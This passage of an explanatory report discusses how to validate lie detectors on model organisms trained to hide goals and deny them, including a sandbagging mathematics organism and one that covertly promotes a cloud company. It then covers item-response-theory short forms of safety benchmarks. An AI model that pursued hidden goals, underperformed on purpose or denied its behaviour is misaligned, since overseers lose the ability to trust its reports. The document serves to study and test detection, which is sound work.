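Other ways of checking beliefs have a similar problem, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. A test with verified labels can therefore contain only lies that someone managed to detect in some setting. It leaves out lies that no method can reveal, which may be the most dangerous.

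### Hundreds of questions, seven kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues asked their organisms 448 different questions, but tested only seven kinds of hidden behaviour, two closely related base models and one training method. If a detector misses one of an organism's denials, it will probably miss others, so the design effect is large. For a claim about other kinds of lie, the variance formula for repeated runs applies if kinds of lie replace items and lies of each kind replace runs.

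Suppose a detector catches 60% of lies on average, and its catch rate varies between kinds of lie with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance is then 0.04 between kinds and 0.20 within them.

| Kinds of lie | Lies per kind | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 7.9 points |
| 7 | 5,000 | 7.6 points |
| 14 | 25 | 5.9 points |
| 70 | 5 | 3.4 points |

Asking each organism 100 times as many questions hardly reduces the error, but spreading the original 350 lies over 70 kinds cuts it by more than half. A detector that worked on all seven kinds could still fail on up to 35% of kinds, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. These calculations are too optimistic because they treat the seven as a random sample, when the researchers actually chose behaviours that they could train and verify, and adapted most of them from earlier organisms.

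Leaving out whole families of deception is a better check than splitting the questions at random. The developer trains the detector and sets its threshold without one family, tests it on that family, and repeats this for each of the others. A random split is much easier to pass because the detector will have seen the same kind of lie in training.

The left-out family must also play no part in choosing between detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on ten more complex deception datasets. But it used 50 examples from each of three of those datasets to find the probe that was best on average, so those three were not completely new. Leaving out a family can't show whether a detector relies on something all the families share. If the same method produced every organism, a detector could pass each test by recognizing traces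 of that method.

### A better result and a disputed label

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested larger probes on AISI's seven types of model organism and a new one, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, almost all written by other models, in which the context shows whether the final answer is false. The training data therefore did not include lies about a hidden goal. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the mathematics organism.

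These results are much more encouraging than AISI's, although the two tests used different questions and comparisons. The probes may not fully explain them, because a simple baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe. The baseline asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The test also used only eight model organisms. If they were a random sample of kinds of hidden goal, the exact confidence interval for the share of kinds on which the probe reaches 0.90 would be 24% to 91%.

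Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that a wrong label explains the result for the mathematics organism, because it may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. When they put an example of its underperformance in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But this organism had done best in AISI's check of unfamiliar tasks. Both findings could be right, since a model may reason about underperforming while it does mathematics, yet not believe it has a hidden goal when it talks about itself.

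The eighth organism raises the same issue. It recommends a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% when the prompt said the user was on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-plan role, the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing where the probe failed. If testers can question a label whenever a detector misses a lie, no result can count against the detector, so they should decide what counts as evidence of belief before running it.

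### Which claims constructed cases can support

Constructed lies are still useful for improving detectors. Smith and colleagues criticise MASK and Liars' Bench but still call them highly valuable. As with hand-picked prompts, a single failure on a well-labelled case is enough to show developers a weakness to work on.

Constructed lies can also show which of two detectors is better at the kinds of lie in the test. If one detector leads on every kind, that is some evidence that it will also lead on kinds that weren't tested. With seven independent kinds and two equally good detectors, one or the other would lead on all seven only one time in 64. A lead that depends on which kinds the testers included is much weaker evidence.

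Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector will be one useful tool among many for auditing a model, even if it partly responds to general misbehaviour. They consider current methods unable to justify stronger claims, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". A detection rate measured on constructed lies can support such a claim only on the assumption that real strategic lies are no harder to catch.

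Smith and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two copies of a model play a game that sometimes rewards lying, and one copy gets a lie detector. Without the detector, each copy should win half the time, so any consistent advantage for the copy that has it shows that the detector helps. About 190 games would be enough to detect a rise in that copy's win rate from 50% to 60%.

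The detector might learn something specific to the game, such as which role tends to lie, so testers would have to vary the rules or use several games. Current models may also struggle to lie well without writing out their reasoning first, and a player who could read that reasoning would probably catch the lies without a detector.

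## Can a few chosen items stand in for a full benchmark?

Running a large benchmark takes a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites 4,200 GPU hours for testing one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Researchers have therefore developed short forms, small sets of items chosen so that a model's answers predict its score on the whole benchmark.

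Predicting a full benchmark's score differs from estimating performance in a population. Choosing items well improves the prediction but doesn't reduce any gap between the full score and the population value. A short form of AIR 2024 could reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's 24% failure rate exactly and still be ten points away from the rate calculated with weights that follow WildChat.

A short form is worthwhile only if it estimates the full score more accurately than a random subset of the same size, which also saves money and has an error that is easy to calculate. If a tester draws n of a benchmark's N items at random, the standard error of the estimated full score is the usual one multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), because the tester has already seen part of the benchmark. For a score of 80% on 200 of 500 items, this factor lowers the standard error from 2.8 percentage points to 2.2.

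### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Many short forms use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a model gets an item right:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Discrimination is how sharply the chance changes around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. (The simple mixed model described earlier gives every item the same discrimination.)

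In a safety test, the right answer is the safe one, so "ability" might mean a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks and found that the items' discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

### How to make a short form

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory to predict language models' full scores. Their method works as follows:

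1. Collect the answers of many earlier models to every item.
2. Estimate the models' abilities and the items' parameters together.
3. Group items with similar parameters and pick the item nearest the centre of each group. These items are the anchors, and each gets a weight equal to its group's share of the benchmark.
4. Run a new model on the anchors only, and find the ability that makes its answers most likely.
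5. Use that ability to calculate the model's chance on every item it did not answer, and combine these chances with its actual answers to get a predicted score.
6. Average the predicted score with the weighted score on the anchors. The anchors count for more when there are many of them or when the formula predicted earlier models poorly.

The original method gives each model several abilities, but one is enough for an example. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in three groups:

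| Anchor | Difficulty | Discrimination | Items in its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 50 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A new model gets the easy and medium anchors right and the hard one wrong, so its weighted score is 80%. Its most likely ability is 0.83, which gives it an 86% chance of getting an easy item right, 84% for a medium one and 46% for a hard one. The score predicted from these chances is 77%, and the average of the two scores is 79%.

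A second model gets the easy and hard anchors right and the medium one wrong. It also has two right answers out of three, but its most likely ability is only 0, because the medium anchor has twice the discrimination and so counts double. Its predicted score is 57%, while its weighted score on the anchors is 70%. A gap this large can mean that the formula doesn't suit the model, but three answers are far too few to tell.

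### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's answers so far. The usual rule is to pick the item with the most information at the current estimate of ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the model's chance of getting the item right. Information is highest for items with high discrimination that the model has an even chance of getting right. In the example above, a test that starts from an ability of 0 would begin with the medium item, which has an information of 1.0, against 0.2 for each of the others. Assuming that abilities follow a standard bell curve, a right answer raises the estimated ability to about 0.5. The hard item then has more information than the easy one (0.24 against 0.15), so it comes next. A wrong answer to the medium item lowers the estimate to about −0.5, and the easy item comes next.

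An adaptive test may give two models different items, so a tester can't compare their raw scores. A strong model and a weak one might each get half their items right because the strong one had harder items. The tester has to compare their estimated abilities or their predicted scores on the full benchmark instead.

### How well do short forms reproduce a score?

Maia Polo and colleagues released short forms of four benchmarks, which estimated full scores with an average error of about two percentage points:

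| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short form |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | about 29,000 | 600 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 100 |
| HELM Lite | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 |

For a model that scores 70% on MMLU, a random subset of 100 questions would have an average error of about 3.7 points, so the short form is about as accurate as 300 or more random questions.

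Maia Polo and colleagues also tested models unlike those used for fitting. The short forms still worked for 40 models specialized in fields such as biology or finance, and for the most recent quarter of the models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. But those recent models came out within about three weeks (30 December to 18 January), so the result shows little about models a year newer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to 192 models' answers to 5,255 safety benchmark items. They repeatedly fitted the prediction formula on a random three-quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items predicted full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the error reduction was 4% to 21%. With 50 items, random subsets did at least as well as adaptively chosen ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

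The paper correctly says that the ten-item tests cut costs by 97% to 99%, but ten random items would cut them by the same amount. The advantage of the chosen items is lower error. If error falls with the square root of the number of items, ten chosen items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks and found that it saved the most items where item discrimination varied widely.

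A fixed short form can also help rank models. Rankings from a 25-item truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.83 with the full ranking, compared with 0.67 for random items. For refusal of harmful requests, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.90, so random items already did well.

A single short form for "safety" would make less sense. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, so these results partly cancel out in an average of all eight benchmarks. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores made the average ranking easier to predict from 25 random items, raising the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness more than safety.

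Selecting items by their fitted discrimination is also like publishing the best of many scores, because some items look good by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while a language-model benchmark may have results from fewer than 200 models.

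With only a handful of earlier models, selecting items may not help at all. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 44 text benchmarks, using subsets of 2% to 50% of the items. The average error was 3.65 points for the tinyBenchmarks method and 3.47 for random subsets. The paper's own method had an error of 2.92 points. It draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few earlier models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. This mainly avoids subsets that are too easy or too hard for nearly every model. Such subsets distort rankings less than scores, because they shift nearly all the models' scores in the same direction.

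### When the new model is stronger

Developers often care most about measuring models that are better than all earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks under two conditions. In the first, they split the models at random into earlier and new ones. In the second, they fitted each method on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

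| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, simple average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random subset, regression on earlier models | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchors and item response theory | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random subset, corrected with predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

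With 50 items, the regression on a random subset predicted full scores for similar models better than the carefully chosen anchors did. This suggests that most of the gain comes from learning how answers to a few items relate to the full score, and that the choice of items matters less. For stronger models, the same regression was off by more than 13 points, and using four times as many items barely reduced the error. The error is mostly bias, because a relation learned from weak models doesn't hold for strong ones.

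Item response theory performed much better, but still no better than a simple average. The average does not depend on earlier models, so its error was about the same in both conditions.

The last row uses a version of prediction-powered inference with predictions based on earlier models' answers instead of a judge's labels. If the subset happens to be easier than the full benchmark, its predicted scores are higher, and the correction lowers the estimate. As with a judge, bad predictions make the correction less useful but don't create a lasting bias. This method beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but only by about 13% on average with 50 items and 2% with 200.

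In Zhang and colleagues' results, the regression on 50 items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a simple average of 100 random items. These figures don't support their claim that a simple average beats every other method when it has twice as many items, even for similar models.

Later work has improved short forms for models similar to those already tested, but it has not removed the limit. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items that predict the full score well and overlap little. With results from 30 or more earlier models, this method usually beat the others on right-or-wrong benchmarks. It still generally did best when they left out whole families of models, so a model from a new developer need not be a problem if its ability is in the usual range. But the predictions were too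 high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using these short forms for models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every item.

### New failures and leaked answers

A short form can miss a new kind of failure even when the new model is no stronger than earlier ones. Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful requests, and every earlier model refused the same 100. Those 100 items don't help distinguish the earlier models, so a method that selects informative items leaves them out. If a new model complies with 20 of them, this adds five percentage points to its failure rate on the full benchmark but doesn't change its result on the short form.

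A method that groups similar items might keep one anchor to represent all 100. The estimated failure rate would then rise by 25 points if that anchor is among the 20 and stay the same if it isn't. A random subset of 50 items would contain 2.5 of the 20 on average, so its expected failure rate would rise by the correct five points.

Leaked answers also distort scores more on a short form than on the full benchmark. Each of the 100 MMLU anchors stands for about 140 questions. If a model's training data contained the answers to ten anchors it would otherwise have got wrong, its weighted score on the anchors would rise by about ten points, while its full score would rise by less than 0.1. Testers can avoid this by drawing a new random subset for each model, although models being compared should still answer the same items. If the whole benchmark has leaked, a short form and a random subset will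 both reproduce the inflated score.

The item formula can help detect some odd results. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, and a statistic called person-fit measures how unlikely it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious either in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs where the extra caution was limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of runs where models were extra cautious throughout, because those results looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. The researchers did not test the statistic on leaked answers.

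Maia Polo and colleagues recommend periodically choosing new anchors and refitting the formula with results from newer models. This requires running some of the new models on the full benchmark, which reduces the saving. Short forms are therefore most useful for frequent tests of similar models, such as successive versions of one model during training.
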